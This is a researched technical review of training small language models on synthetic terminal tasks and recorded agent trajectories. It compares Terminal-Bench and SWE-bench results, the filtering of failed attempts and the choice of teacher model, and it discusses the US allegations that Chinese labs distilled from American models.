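Command-line tools are ordinary programs, so developers can run practice tasks in a real container instead of having a model imitate the tools. The hard parts are producing thousands of internally consistent tasks and deciding which recorded attempts, or trajectories, to train on. Several teams have raised Qwen3-32B's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from under 5% to about 30% by training it on such trajectories. The highest of these scores came from only about 3,200 of them.

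### Building tasks that a program can check

Most practice tasks have the same four parts as a Terminal-Bench task: an instruction, a container, tests and a reference solution. For example, the container might hold a week of a web server's logs, and the instruction might be to create a file called `failures.json` with the number of failed requests on each day. The tests, which the agent never sees, would check that the file exists, covers all seven days and has the right counts. The reference solution would be a short script that produces the correct file.

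When a model writes all four parts, they can easily contradict each other. If the tests look for `failures.json` in a folder that the instruction never mentions, even a perfect agent will fail. FACET, the method of Shi and colleagues, reduces such contradictions by building the container first. A model then writes the instruction, the solution and the tests, in that order, and can read the container's actual files at each stage. The finished task has to meet four conditions:

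1. The container builds and starts.
2. The tests fail before anyone has done any work.
3. The reference solution runs from a clean start.
4. The tests pass afterwards.

The second condition catches tests that an agent could pass by doing nothing. Of 7,446 candidate tasks, 2,856 met all four conditions without repairs and another 3,222 met them after repairs. Writing the solution before the tests worked more often than the reverse. Of 88 task ideas, 29 worked only when the solution was written first, and nine worked only when the tests were written first.

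Ideas for tasks usually come from people. FACET starts from skills, which are instruction files that people publish to show an agent how to do a particular job. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) starts from questions on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help each other. Its pipeline, Terminal-Lego, uses only questions with an accepted answer, so every task is based on a problem that somebody had and solved.

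### Recording an attempt and learning from it

To collect trajectories, a team runs a teacher model on the tasks, often in the Terminus 2 harness, and saves everything the model writes and the terminal's output. The team then uses the tests to label each attempt as passed or failed. Many teams record several attempts per task. *SWE-Master* (2026) describes 3 to 12 attempts at each programming issue, and the results also show how hard the issue is.

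The student learns to predict the recorded text one token at a time. Its loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_t m_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}), \qquad N = \sum_t m_t$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position *t*, and $p_\theta$ is the probability the student assigns to it given all earlier tokens. The mask $m_t$ is 1 for tokens in the agent's turns and 0 for all others. A recorded agent token adds 0.11 to the sum if the student assigns it a probability of 0.9, and 2.3 if the probability is 0.1.

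The mask restricts the loss to text that the student will have to write itself. At test time, the harness supplies the instruction and the terminal's output. If the loss included that output, much of the training would go toward predicting text such as long compiler logs, and the student might learn to make up a command's result instead of waiting for the real one. The output still stays in the context, because the student has to learn which command to write after a given error.

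The formula weights every recorded command equally, including mistaken ones, so teams have to select trajectories carefully or mask the bad steps.

### Nemotron-Terminal's 490,000 trajectories

Pi and colleagues at Nvidia built a collection of about 490,500 trajectories, using tasks from two sources. They trained three Qwen3 models on it and named the resulting models Nemotron-Terminal.

Existing problem sets supplied 226,313 trajectories, about 163,000 on mathematics and about 32,000 each on programming and code repair. Software puts each problem into the Terminus 2 prompt and places any faulty code files in the container. These tasks have no tests.

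The other 264,207 trajectories come from tasks that a model wrote. For about half of them, the model adapted an existing problem, for instance by adding input files and tests to a scientific computing exercise. For the rest, it combined three to five basic skills from one of nine domains, such as security or data processing, into a new task. Pi and colleagues prepared one container for each domain instead of one for each task, so the tasks took far fewer resources to produce. They wrote no reference solutions, because correct ones are too hard to produce without human checking. As a result, nobody has confirmed that every task is solvable.

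The teacher was the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.2, which solves 38.2% of Terminal-Bench 2.0. Pi and colleagues removed every prompt that shared a run of 14 tokens with the benchmark. Training raised Qwen3-8B's score from 2.5% to 13.0%, Qwen3-14B's from 4.0% to 20.2% and Qwen3-32B's from 3.4% to 27.4%. The next table shows the results for each category with at least three tasks.

| Category | Tasks | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
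|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 24 | 1.7% to 9.2% | 5.0% to 31.7% |
| System administration | 9 | 13.3% to 22.2% | 6.7% to 31.1% |
| Security | 8 | 0% to 12.5% | 2.5% to 27.5% |
| Data science | 8 | 2.5% to 7.5% | 0% to 27.5% |
| Scientific computing | 7 | 0% to 0% | 2.9% to 0% |
| Data processing | 4 | 0% to 35.0% | 5.0% to 50.0% |
| Model training | 4 | 0% to 5.0% | 0% to 50.0% |
| File operations | 4 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 5.0% |
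| Mathematics | 4 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 0% |
| Debugging | 3 | 0% to 20.0% | 0% to 33.3% |
| Machine learning | 3 | 0% to 6.7% | 0% to 13.3% |

The percentages for the small categories are very rough, since 50% of four tasks is only two tasks. Software engineering accounts for about 6 of the 21 additional tasks the 32B model solves, more than any other category. Mathematics problems made up a third of the training data, but neither model solved any of the mathematics tasks.

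Further tests on Qwen3-8B suggest that much of the collection was unnecessary. The model scored 9.7% when trained with only the existing problem sets, 12.4% with only the model-written tasks, and 13.0% with the full collection. It also scored 12.4% with only the tasks built from basic skills, which make up 29% of the collection.

### Better results from far fewer trajectories

Yang and colleagues raised Qwen3-32B to 24.3% and Qwen3-8B to 11.8% by training them on 15,300 Terminal-Lego trajectories. They also trained Qwen3-32B on three random samples of about the same size from Nemotron-Terminal's skill-based tasks, which gave 19.9%, 17.2% and 17.9%, an average of 18.3%. DeepSeek-V3.2 was the teacher for both collections, so the difference in scores mainly reflects the tasks.

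If single runs vary as much as they did for Wu and colleagues, two three-run averages on the same 89 tasks typically differ by about three points by chance. Terminal-Lego's six-point lead is about twice that, so its trajectories are probably better training data than Nemotron-Terminal's. Using all 490,500 of Nemotron-Terminal's trajectories instead of 15,000 adds nine points. That is about five doublings of the data, so as a rough estimate, each doubling adds slightly less than two points.

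Fan and colleagues, at Tencent, did better with 10,680 trajectories. Their method, SkillSynth, arranges 57,214 published skills in a network where each skill leads from one situation to another. A path through the network describes a plausible job because each skill starts where the previous one ended. The team turned these paths into 3,560 tasks and recorded three attempts at each, with MiniMax M2.7 as the teacher. Qwen3-32B reached 29.6% after training on these trajectories.

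Fan and colleagues also built tasks from the same number of single skills and of random skill combinations, and trained Qwen3-32B on each set. The model scored 21.3% with single skills and 25.8% with random combinations. With the number of starting ideas held constant, the choice of tasks changed the score by up to eight points. Random combinations tended to produce tasks with many small requirements but few steps. The network also produced the hardest tasks, which may explain part of its benefit. The full set cost about $97,000, or $27.30 per usable task.

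Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal-World*, spent about $1,000 on 5,723 trajectories, and Qwen3-32B scored 31.5% after training on them. They used the same teacher as Pi and colleagues, so a stronger teacher can't explain the result. But they gave the teacher a step-by-step guide to each task, which made its attempts shorter and more direct. They removed the guides before training; when they left them in, Qwen3-8B's score fell from 15.7% to 13.5%, perhaps because the student learned to rely on instructions it wouldn't have at test time.

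The highest score, 31.8%, comes from the 3,221 trajectories in *Meta-Task* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2026), which treats writing a practice task as a terminal task. An agent working in a container looks at an example, writes all the parts of a new task, runs them and fixes what breaks. The team produced about 15,000 tasks this way and recorded 14,040 attempts, of which 5,004 passed. A model then reviewed the successful attempts and removed 1,783, mainly because the task gave away its answer or the attempt was too short to be much use for training.

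Without that review, the 5,004 successful attempts gave 28.5%. The 3.3-point improvement is about the size of a typical chance difference, so it is only weak evidence that the review helped, but discarding a third of the data did not visibly lower the score. Meta-Task's stronger teacher may also explain some of its lead over Nemotron-Terminal, because Qwen3.5-397B solves 52.5% of the benchmark and Nemotron-Terminal's teacher, DeepSeek-V3.2, solves only 38.2%.

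Within a single collection, more data nearly always helped, so these results don't mean that small collections are better. Pan and colleagues' scores rose as they went from 1,000 to 2,000 to 3,221 trajectories, and Cheng and colleagues got 12.4% from Qwen3-8B with 2,300 trajectories and 15.7% with their full collection. Training on a small set of demanding tasks can also help little. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) reports that training on 1,272 runs at unusually long tasks raised Qwen3-8B only from 2.6% to 4.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.1.

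### Looking before acting

Yang and colleagues looked for the features that make a trajectory useful to a student. Their answer is that the agent should inspect the files it is about to change, act, and then check the result. They measure part of this behaviour with the targeted observation ratio:

$$\text{TOR} = \frac{\text{actions preceded by a look at the same file or folder}}{\text{all actions}}$$

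Reading `parser.py` before editing it counts towards the ratio, while listing an unrelated folder doesn't.

They tested the idea in several ways, using successful attempts in each case.

- **Selection.** From five attempts at each of about 1,100 hard tasks, they chose either the attempt with a high ratio or the one with a low ratio. Qwen3-32B scored 14.6% after training on the first set and 11.8% after training on the second. A random choice gave 13.8%.
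- **Masking.** They left the turns that only inspect something in the context but excluded them from the loss. Qwen3-32B fell from 20.6% to 13.8%, and Qwen3-8B from 10.5% to 3.8%.
- **Prompting.** They told the teacher, here Claude Opus 4.6, to inspect the environment thoroughly before changing anything. Its ratio rose from 2.5% to 6.6%, and the score of the 32B student trained on its attempts rose from 15.4% to 19.5%.

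The selection and prompting differences are small enough that either could be due to chance. The masking effect is much larger, but masking also removed 40% of the turns that the student learned from. For a fairer comparison, the team masked equal numbers of turns. The student scored 17.2% when the masked turns were relevant inspections, 19.7% when they were irrelevant ones and 19.1% when they were a random mix. All the tests favour inspecting before acting, so Yang and colleagues are probably right about the direction of the effect, though its size is uncertain.

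A 32B student trained on the longest successful attempts at a task scored slightly lower than one trained on the shortest, which contained fewer errors (12.7% compared with 13.9%). The team therefore found no support for the popular alternative view that students benefit from training on examples of a teacher making mistakes and recovering.

### The dispute over failed attempts

Pi et al. and Fan et al. train on failed attempts as well as successful ones, because a student model can learn from failures how to diagnose errors and recover from them. Shi et al. and Pan et al. discard failed attempts. Neither Fan et al. nor Shi et al. reports an experiment that tests their choice.

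Pi and colleagues keep failed attempts in their training data, and the effect looks large. Qwen3-8B scored 12.4% after training on all the attempts at model-written tasks and 5.1% after training on only the successful ones. But the full set had 264,207 trajectories and the successful set only 83,448, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of including failures from the effect of having more data. The 5.1% is also oddly low, since Yang and colleagues got 10.5% from the same student and teacher with 8,100 successes. Perhaps Pi and colleagues' successes came mostly from easy tasks. Their tests may also have been unreliable, as there were no reference solutions to check them against.

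Cheng and colleagues ran a fairer test, with about 2,300 trajectories in each set.

| Training data | Trajectories | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes and failures | 5,700 | 15.7% | 21.3% |
| Successes and failures | 2,300 | 12.4% | 18.0% |
| Successes only | 2,300 | 10.1% | 15.7% |
| Successes, with failures as examples to avoid | 5,700 | 9.0% | 14.6% |

At equal size, including failures added 2.3 points, or two tasks out of 89, for each student. Luck could easily produce this difference, since every score in the table equals a whole number of tasks, which suggests that each comes from a single run. Training the student to avoid failed attempts gave the lowest scores. Cheng and colleagues explain that a failed attempt contains many correct steps, and that penalising the whole attempt discourages those too.

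Yang and colleagues trained students on 2,500 failed attempts alone. Qwen3-32B reached 16.1%, up from 3.4% as released, but Qwen3-8B reached only 3.5%. When trained instead on 1,700 successes with no error messages, the two models reached 19.1% and 7.9%, respectively. Training on failures can therefore improve a larger student considerably, though less than training on successes.

This fits the earlier evidence on failed attempts. Many missed only one or two checks, so most of their steps were probably sound. The final step is the most harmful to copy, because agents often submitted work they hadn't properly checked, and a student model may learn to do the same.

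Discarding failures therefore seems reasonable when successes are plentiful, but if successes are scarce or the tests are unreliable, keeping failures is probably better than losing half the data. Some teams avoid the choice by reusing parts of failures. *Motif 3* (2026), a report on training a language model, describes using a preliminary model to find the decisions that caused failures, then training on corrected versions of those decisions.

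A team can also filter trajectories by the agent's behaviour instead of the outcome. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) compares the two approaches for agents that train other models. Filtering by behaviour gave a higher overall score (30.7 versus 26.1), but filtering by outcome improved results in slightly more settings (eight of twelve versus seven).

### Why newer starting models gain less

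For FACET, Shi and colleagues trained three Qwen3.5 models on 1,200 of DeepSeek V4 Pro's successful attempts. The models gained only 7 to 8 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1, while the older Qwen3-32B gained 21 to 28 points on version 2.0 after training on the full collections described above.

The amount of data explains much of this contrast. With only 1,100 randomly chosen Terminal-Lego trajectories, Qwen3-32B gained about 10 points, not much more than the newer models gained from FACET. When Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B on 32,000 trajectories, it gained 11.9 points.

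The rest of the contrast probably comes from what the models could already do. Qwen3-32B scores only 3.4%, so it seems to lack basic habits of terminal work, such as replying in the right format, reading files before editing them and continuing after an error. A thousand examples can teach these habits. Qwen3.5-27B solves two tasks in five without help, so it must already have most of them. The tasks it still fails are more likely to require knowledge or careful planning, which are harder to learn by imitation.

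Nemotron-Terminal's student, Qwen3-32B, closed 69% of the gap to its teacher, while FACET's student, Qwen3.5-27B, closed 21%. The gaps were similar in size before training. DeepSeek-V3.2 was 35 points above Qwen3-32B, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which scores 73.0% in Shi and colleagues' test, was 32 points above Qwen3.5-27B. A weaker teacher relative to the student therefore doesn't explain FACET's smaller gain.

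Harder practice tasks may help newer models more. *Recursive Synthesis for Long-Horizon Terminal Tasks* (2026) describes building tasks in successive rounds and training models on attempts at the tasks from one, two and three rounds. Scores rose with every round. On Terminal-Bench Hard, a separate set of difficult tasks, Qwen3.5-27B improved from 22.7% to 28.3% and a Qwen3.5 model with 122 billion parameters improved from 20.0% to 30.0%.

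Waiting for the next release can raise scores more than training the current model. In Shi and colleagues' test, Qwen3.6-27B scored 53.9% with no extra training, 6 points higher than their trained Qwen3.5-27B.

### Repairing code repositories

SWE-smith, a 2025 dataset, made repair tasks much cheaper to produce by planting faults in working code, so the project's existing tests could check the repair. According to *SWE-Lego* (2026), it has 50,000 tasks from 128 repositories, with 5,000 usable trajectories. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) reports that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained on this data solved 40.2% of SWE-bench Verified.

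The strongest successors from 2026 score above 60%. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* introduces Scale-SWE, which uses tasks from real projects and brings Qwen3-30B-A3B to 64.0%. *daVinci-Env* (2026) reports 22.0% for the same model before training and 62.4% for its own OpenSWE-32B. *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (2026) describes training in two stages, first on attempts made without running code and then on attempts that ran it. The first stage alone gave 57.5%, and both together gave 62.2%. These results don't show which of the three best models is ahead, because each score is based on 500 tasks and has a standard error of about two points.

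*Immersion in the GitHub Universe* also compares SWE-smith with SWE-Gym, a set of about 2,400 real issues, using the same training procedure for both. SWE-smith gave slightly worse results despite having about twenty times as many tasks. The paper concludes that real tasks are more useful for training than large numbers of synthetic ones. That is plausible, but the difference was small, and the paper promotes its own collection of real tasks.

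Zheng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Prime*, give the best evidence that a successful repair isn't always a good example. They started with 32,161 successful attempts by Qwen3-Coder and scored each one on five points:

- whether the agent inspected the code before its first edit and ran a check after its last;
- how often its tool calls worked, compared with other attempts;
- whether it avoided repeating an identical call straight away;
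- whether it avoided looking up the real fix in the project's version history;
- whether its change was about as small as the real fix.

Zheng and colleagues scored the last point by multiplying two ratios. If the real fix changes one file and 20 lines and the agent changes two files and 40 lines, the score is ½ × ½, or 0.25. They grouped similar issues and kept the highest-scoring attempts in each group, which made up 10% of all attempts. A model then rated stretches of each remaining attempt, and they excluded the poor stretches from the loss but left them in the context.

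Training on this small selection beat training on the full set for all three small models, on both SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. The largest relative improvements were 24.2% on Verified and 12.2% on Pro. A 24.2% relative improvement would raise a score of 40% to about 50%. A random 10% of the attempts did substantially worse than the selected 10%, so the benefit came from the selection and masking rather than from using less data.

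### The results side by side

The table lists the main results for small models. All terminal scores come from the Terminus 2 harness. A dash means the source used here gives no score for the starting model in the same set-up.

| Method | Starting model | Training data | Harness | Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Terminal | Qwen3-8B | 490,500 trajectories | Terminus 2 | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 2.5% | 13.0% |
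| Nemotron-Terminal | Qwen3-32B | 490,500 | Terminus 2 | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 3.4% | 27.4% |
| Terminal-Lego | Qwen3-8B | 15,300 | Terminus 2 | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 2.5% | 11.8% |
| Terminal-Lego | Qwen3-32B | 15,300 | Terminus 2 | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 3.4% | 24.3% |
| SkillSynth | Qwen3-8B | 10,680 | Terminus 2 | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | – | 13.5% |
| SkillSynth | Qwen3-32B | 10,680 | Terminus 2 | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | – | 29.6% |
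| Terminal-World | Qwen3-8B | 5,723 | Terminus 2 | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 2.2% | 15.7% |
| Terminal-World | Qwen3-32B | 5,723 | Terminus 2 | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 4.5% | 31.5% |
| Meta-Task | Qwen3-14B | 3,221 | Terminus 2 | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 5.2% | 22.5% |
| Meta-Task | Qwen3-32B | 3,221 | Terminus 2 | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 4.1% | 31.8% |
| FACET | Qwen3.5-4B | 1,200 | Terminus 2 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 17.6% | 24.7% |
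| FACET | Qwen3.5-9B | 1,200 | Terminus 2 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 27.3% | 35.6% |
| FACET | Qwen3.5-27B | 1,200 | Terminus 2 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 40.8% | 47.6% |
| SWE-smith (2025) | Qwen2.5, 32B | 5,000 | SWE-agent | SWE-bench Verified | – | 40.2% |
| SWE-Lego | Qwen3-32B | 14,100 solved and 4,000 partly solved attempts | OpenHands | SWE-bench Verified | – | 52.6% |
| SWE-Hero | a 32B model | attempts without, then with, running code | OpenHands | SWE-bench Verified | – | 62.2% |
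| OpenSWE | Qwen2.5-32B | attempts in synthesised environments | SWE-agent | SWE-bench Verified | – | 62.4% |
| Scale-SWE | Qwen3-30B-A3B | attempts at tasks from real projects | OpenHands | SWE-bench Verified | 22.0% | 64.0% |

Pan and colleagues list Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores for proprietary models in the same harness: 32.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 35.2% for GPT-5 and 64.7% for GPT-5.3-Codex. The best student models built on Qwen3-32B have roughly caught up with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came out in 2025, but solve only half as many tasks as GPT-5.3-Codex. On SWE-bench Verified, Scale-SWE scores 64.0%, close to the 63.0% that CAISI measured for GPT-5 and 17 points below what it measured for GPT-5.5, although CAISI used a different harness.

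## Choosing the model that produces the training data

Most teams in the last two sections generated their synthetic trajectories with a proprietary model or a large open-weight one. A developer can also have the student model attempt the tasks and train it on the attempts that succeed.

### Quality, cost and permission

Proprietary models are generally the strongest teachers because they solve more tasks, but their makers sell only the text the models generate. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains that distillation in its original sense needs information these services don't expose. Suppose a teacher is about to type a command and gives `cat` a 55% chance and `head` a 40% chance. A developer with the teacher's weights can train the student to match both numbers, while one who buys the text sees only that the teacher typed `cat`. *How distillation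 is used today* suggests that open-weight models may also be easier to distill from because developers can modify them.

If a teacher model's attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, a successful trajectory to train on costs *c*/*p* on average. If an open-weight teacher charges $0.05 per attempt and solves 25% of the tasks, each success costs $0.20. If a proprietary teacher charges $0.50 and solves 60%, each success costs $0.83. On harder tasks, where their success rates are 1% and 30%, the costs are $5.00 and $1.67, so the proprietary teacher is cheaper. Either teacher is likely to cost far less than hiring people. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a developer at the AI company Zyphra, calls distillation vastly cheaper than human data and nearly as good.

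Permission is the main obstacle to using a proprietary teacher. OpenAI's terms restrict using its models' output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's restrict training competing systems without its permission, according to *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (Reuters, in AsiaOne, 2026). These terms can also apply when a proprietary model has a role other than teacher, such as writing the tasks or playing the customer. scaling01 argues that even using a stronger model to grade a weaker one's answers can count as distillation.

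Open-weight teacher models usually come with more permissive terms than proprietary ones, and a model trained on its own output doesn't need another company's. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* notes that under current rules, Western companies can lawfully train on Chinese open-weight models that allegedly learned from American proprietary ones, but can't train on the American models directly.

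### Can a student outdo its teacher?

A student model trained on all of a teacher model's attempts also learns to copy its mistakes, so it will probably end up at or below the teacher's pass rate. If the failed attempts are removed first, the student learns only from the successful ones.

Suppose a teacher model attempts 1,000 practice tasks once each. It has a 90% chance of solving each of 300 easy tasks, a 26% chance on each of 500 harder ones, and no chance on the other 200, so its overall pass rate is 40%. The verifier keeps only the successful trajectories, about 400, so the student isn't trained on the 60% of attempts that failed. But two thirds of the student's examples come from the 300 easy tasks, and none come from the 200 that the teacher can't solve.

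More attempts help with the middle group. If the teacher solves a task 26% of the time, it has a 91% chance (1 − 0.74⁸) of solving it at least once in eight attempts. It now provides a correct example for about 755 tasks, and if the developer keeps one per task, the easy tasks make up only 40% of the data. Filtering can therefore lift the training data well above the teacher's average, but it can't add examples for the last 200 tasks, which the teacher never solves regardless of the number of attempts.

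The same logic allows a model to learn from itself. If *R* is 1 for a successful attempt *y* and 0 for a failure, the direction in which training should move the model's parameters θ to raise its pass rate *J* is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\big[R(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y)\big]$$

Failed attempts contribute nothing to this average, so it points in the direction that makes the successful attempts more likely. Supervised fine-tuning on the successful attempts moves the model in the same direction, so training a model on its own successes is a simple form of reinforcement learning. The two methods match exactly only at the start, because the model changes during training while the recorded attempts stay the same.

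### A model trained on its own family's successes

*Recursive Synthesis for Long-Horizon Terminal Tasks* describes using DeepSeek V4 Pro to generate command-line tasks from an initial set of 639. The model extended each task's reference solution, then updated the tests and instruction to match. Accepted tasks became the starting point for the next round, and fifteen rounds produced 37,484 tasks at about $0.05 each. Qwen3.5 models attempted the tasks, and the team trained Qwen3.5-27B on successful attempts at tasks from the first three rounds. In a separate experiment, they trained the released Qwen3.5-27B with reinforcement learning on tasks from all fifteen rounds.

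| Model | Terminal-Bench 2 | Terminal-Bench Hard | Long-Horizon Terminal Bench (partial credit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B as released | 41.2% | 22.7% | 18.1% |
| After training on successful attempts | 47.9% | 28.3% | 22.4% |
| After reinforcement learning instead | 49.4% | 32.0% | 22.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.7% | 36.0% | 30.0% |

The 6.7-point gain on Terminal-Bench 2 is about two standard errors if single runs vary as much as they did for Wu and colleagues. The gain is probably real, because scores also rose on the other two benchmarks and for a larger, 122-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model. Some of the attempts used for training may have come from that larger model rather than from the 27B model itself. But the trained 27B model scored higher than the 43.8% that the larger model scored before training.

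The experiment shows that a small model can improve without copying a stronger model's attempts, given good tasks and a reliable verifier. It doesn't show that the small model could have improved alone, because V4 Pro, a stronger model, wrote the tasks and the tests used to decide which attempts to keep.

Reinforcement learning closed 79% of the gap to V4 Pro on Terminal-Bench 2 but only 33% on the long tasks. All the models ran with reasoning turned off, which probably helps explain why V4 Pro scored so far below the 73.0% that Shi and colleagues measured on Terminal-Bench 2.1. The student may therefore trail V4 Pro's best performance by more than the table shows.

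Filtering becomes less useful in the later rounds. V4 Pro solved 90% of first-round tasks within four attempts but only 2.5% of those from round fifteen. A weaker student would produce almost no successes to learn from on the round-fifteen tasks. Reinforcement learning can still use these tasks if it gives partial credit, because V4 Pro's attempts at them passed 17% of the checks on average.

The team also compared its data with five public collections of terminal trajectories, using the same amount of training text for each. Qwen3.5-27B scored 46.8% after training on the team's 11,531 attempts by Qwen3.5 models, and between 39.7% and 42.7% after training on the others. The lowest score came from Nemotron-Terminal's skill-based tasks. Their teacher, DeepSeek-V3.2, is slightly weaker on this benchmark than the student was before training, and Pi and colleagues had kept its failed attempts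 in the data. A student that copies a weaker teacher's unfiltered attempts may well get worse, though the student's 1.5-point drop could also be chance.

The team credits its tasks for the advantage, but the collections also differ in their teachers. FACET gives a rough idea of how much the teacher matters. Training on its 1,200 successful attempts by V4 Pro raised the same student's score by 6.8 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1, while training on the 11,531 attempts by Qwen3.5 models raised it by 5.6 points on Terminal-Bench 2. The stronger teacher may have reduced the number of examples needed more than it raised the final score, though the two studies also used different tasks and settings.

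### Open teachers compared with proprietary ones

*Simulating Complex Multi-Turn Tool Calling Interactions in Stateless Execution Environments* (Crouse, Abdelaziz and colleagues, 2026) uses an open-weight teacher, gpt-oss-120b, partly because of its licence. The method, DiGiT-TC, needs only descriptions of the tools, and a model makes up the tools' replies. The teacher first writes a chain of calls, such as looking up a film's showtimes and then booking two seats for the first one. It then writes a request that leaves some of the calls unstated, such as "I want to book two tickets". Finally, the teacher works out the calls again from the request alone, and the software discards the example if the new calls leave out any input to the original chain, such as the film's title.

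The team trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 of these conversations and compared its performance on the multi-turn part of BFCL version 3 with that of student models trained using other methods.

| Method | Type of teacher | Student | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | Llama-3.1-8B | 9.3% |
| APIGen-MT | proprietary | Llama-3.1-8B | 69.1% |
| ToolACE-MT | proprietary | Llama-3.1-8B | 40.3% |
| MAS | proprietary | Llama-3.1-8B | 31.4% |
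| DiGiT-TC | open-weight | Llama-3.1-8B | 27.0% |
| Magnet | proprietary | Qwen-Coder-7B | 26.5% |
| ToolWeave | open-weight | Llama-3.1-8B | 25.0% |
| Toucan | open-weight | Qwen2.5-7B | 22.6% |

Students of proprietary teachers take the top three places, and Crouse and colleagues suspect that their weaker teacher explains at least some of the gap. They may be right, but the teacher can't explain all of it, because scores with proprietary teachers range over more than 40 points, and Magnet, which used Gemini, is level with DiGiT-TC. The details of the method also matter a lot. In tests with 2,000 examples, the student scored 24.1% with the full method, 15.9% without the check on the calls and 15.0% when every request spelled out all of its calls.

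Like Simia, DiGiT-TC can't check the final state of a database, so Crouse and colleagues expect it to do worse than methods that can. Its student improved only from 17.0% to 17.6% on τ²-bench. Large gains on that benchmark are possible with an open-weight teacher. AgenticQwen also used one, and its 8-billion-parameter student nearly doubled its retail score.

APIGen-MT's result is also evidence that a student model can outscore its teacher. Its student scored 69.1%, while GPT-4o, which Crouse and colleagues name as the teacher, scored 50.0% on the same test.

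### The dispute over distillation from American models

Much of the best small-model training relies on large open-weight models from China. People disagree about how much the development of those models relied on American proprietary ones.

On 8 September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of "industrial-scale" distillation. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), says distillation is core to the companies' strategy and that they used proxy services to evade access restrictions. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) summarises the allegations by company, including millions of exchanges with Claude and GPT models by Moonshot, and billions of tokens taken from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by Z.ai.

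Some details of the advisory are inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the sources that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 for its R1 and V3 models, but neither of those two sources was out by mid-2025. R1 had appeared in January of that year, so they could have contributed only to later versions. The advisory also says that Moonshot used Claude Fable 5 data to train Kimi K3. This is possible, but Moonshot announced K3 only 37 days after Fable 5's release, so most of K3's training almost certainly came earlier. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers had pointed to a lack of evidence when US officials accused Moonshot of intellectual-property theft in July.

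Chinese developers have publicly described doing some distillation. The Reuters review covers more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one paper, from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them and trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the translations. They also warned that relying too heavily on distillation would make developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs.

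Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique at talks with the US Commerce Department in July. According to AsiaOne, the officials said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments. A US official familiar with the talks said Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

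### Could distillation explain the narrowing?

The alleged volume is large enough to improve a model's agentic performance. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* lists the exchanges with Claude that Anthropic attributes to four of the companies: at least 28.8 million for Alibaba, 13 million for MiniMax, 3.4 million for Moonshot and 150,000 for DeepSeek. If an agentic attempt takes about 20 exchanges, even DeepSeek's total would make about 7,500 trajectories. Terminal-World raised Qwen3-32B's score by 27 points with fewer trajectories than that. But large models that already work well as agents would probably gain much less.

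The volumes also don't match the results. Moonshot makes the leading open-weight model, but its count is about an eighth of Alibaba's. This is only weak evidence against distillation as the main cause, because the counts cover different periods, include only Claude and don't measure data quality.

The timing also fits poorly with the US official's view. On a chart of ECI scores in the SCSP report, the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrinks from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then widens to about 9 by November. The earliest campaigns in the advisory began in late 2024, and several began in 2025 or later, so most of the narrowing on this index came before most of the alleged distillation. However, earlier campaigns may have gone unnoticed, and without distillation the gap might have widened further in 2025.

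Results on the Artificial Analysis index suggest the opposite. scaling01 looked for a sudden acceleration that might mark the start of large-scale distillation, and found that Chinese developers had improved faster than American ones on this index since some time between August and October 2025. scaling01 doesn't put much trust in this test, because catching up may be easier than leading and developers can train towards the skills that the index measures. The comparison also features the two fastest-improving Chinese companies, which may have been lucky.

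Chinese companies are short of computing power, which makes it plausible that they use a shortcut such as distillation. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai (then called Zhipu AI) combined. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) also list other possible shortcuts, including smuggled chips, purchased practice environments, espionage and the use of American models as research assistants.

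The Zyphra developer thinks distilled data mostly gives a model a starting point, and the big gains come from reinforcement learning. The small-model studies described earlier don't support this as a general rule, since imitation brought the larger gain in all four cases. But large developers may run far more reinforcement learning, so the balance could be different for them.

The most direct test would be to train two copies of the same model, one on proprietary outputs and the other on an equal amount of data from open-weight teachers or its own successful attempts, and then give both the same reinforcement learning. The difference between their scores would measure what the proprietary outputs added. The accused companies could run this test, but an outsider would need their training data and a lot of computing power.

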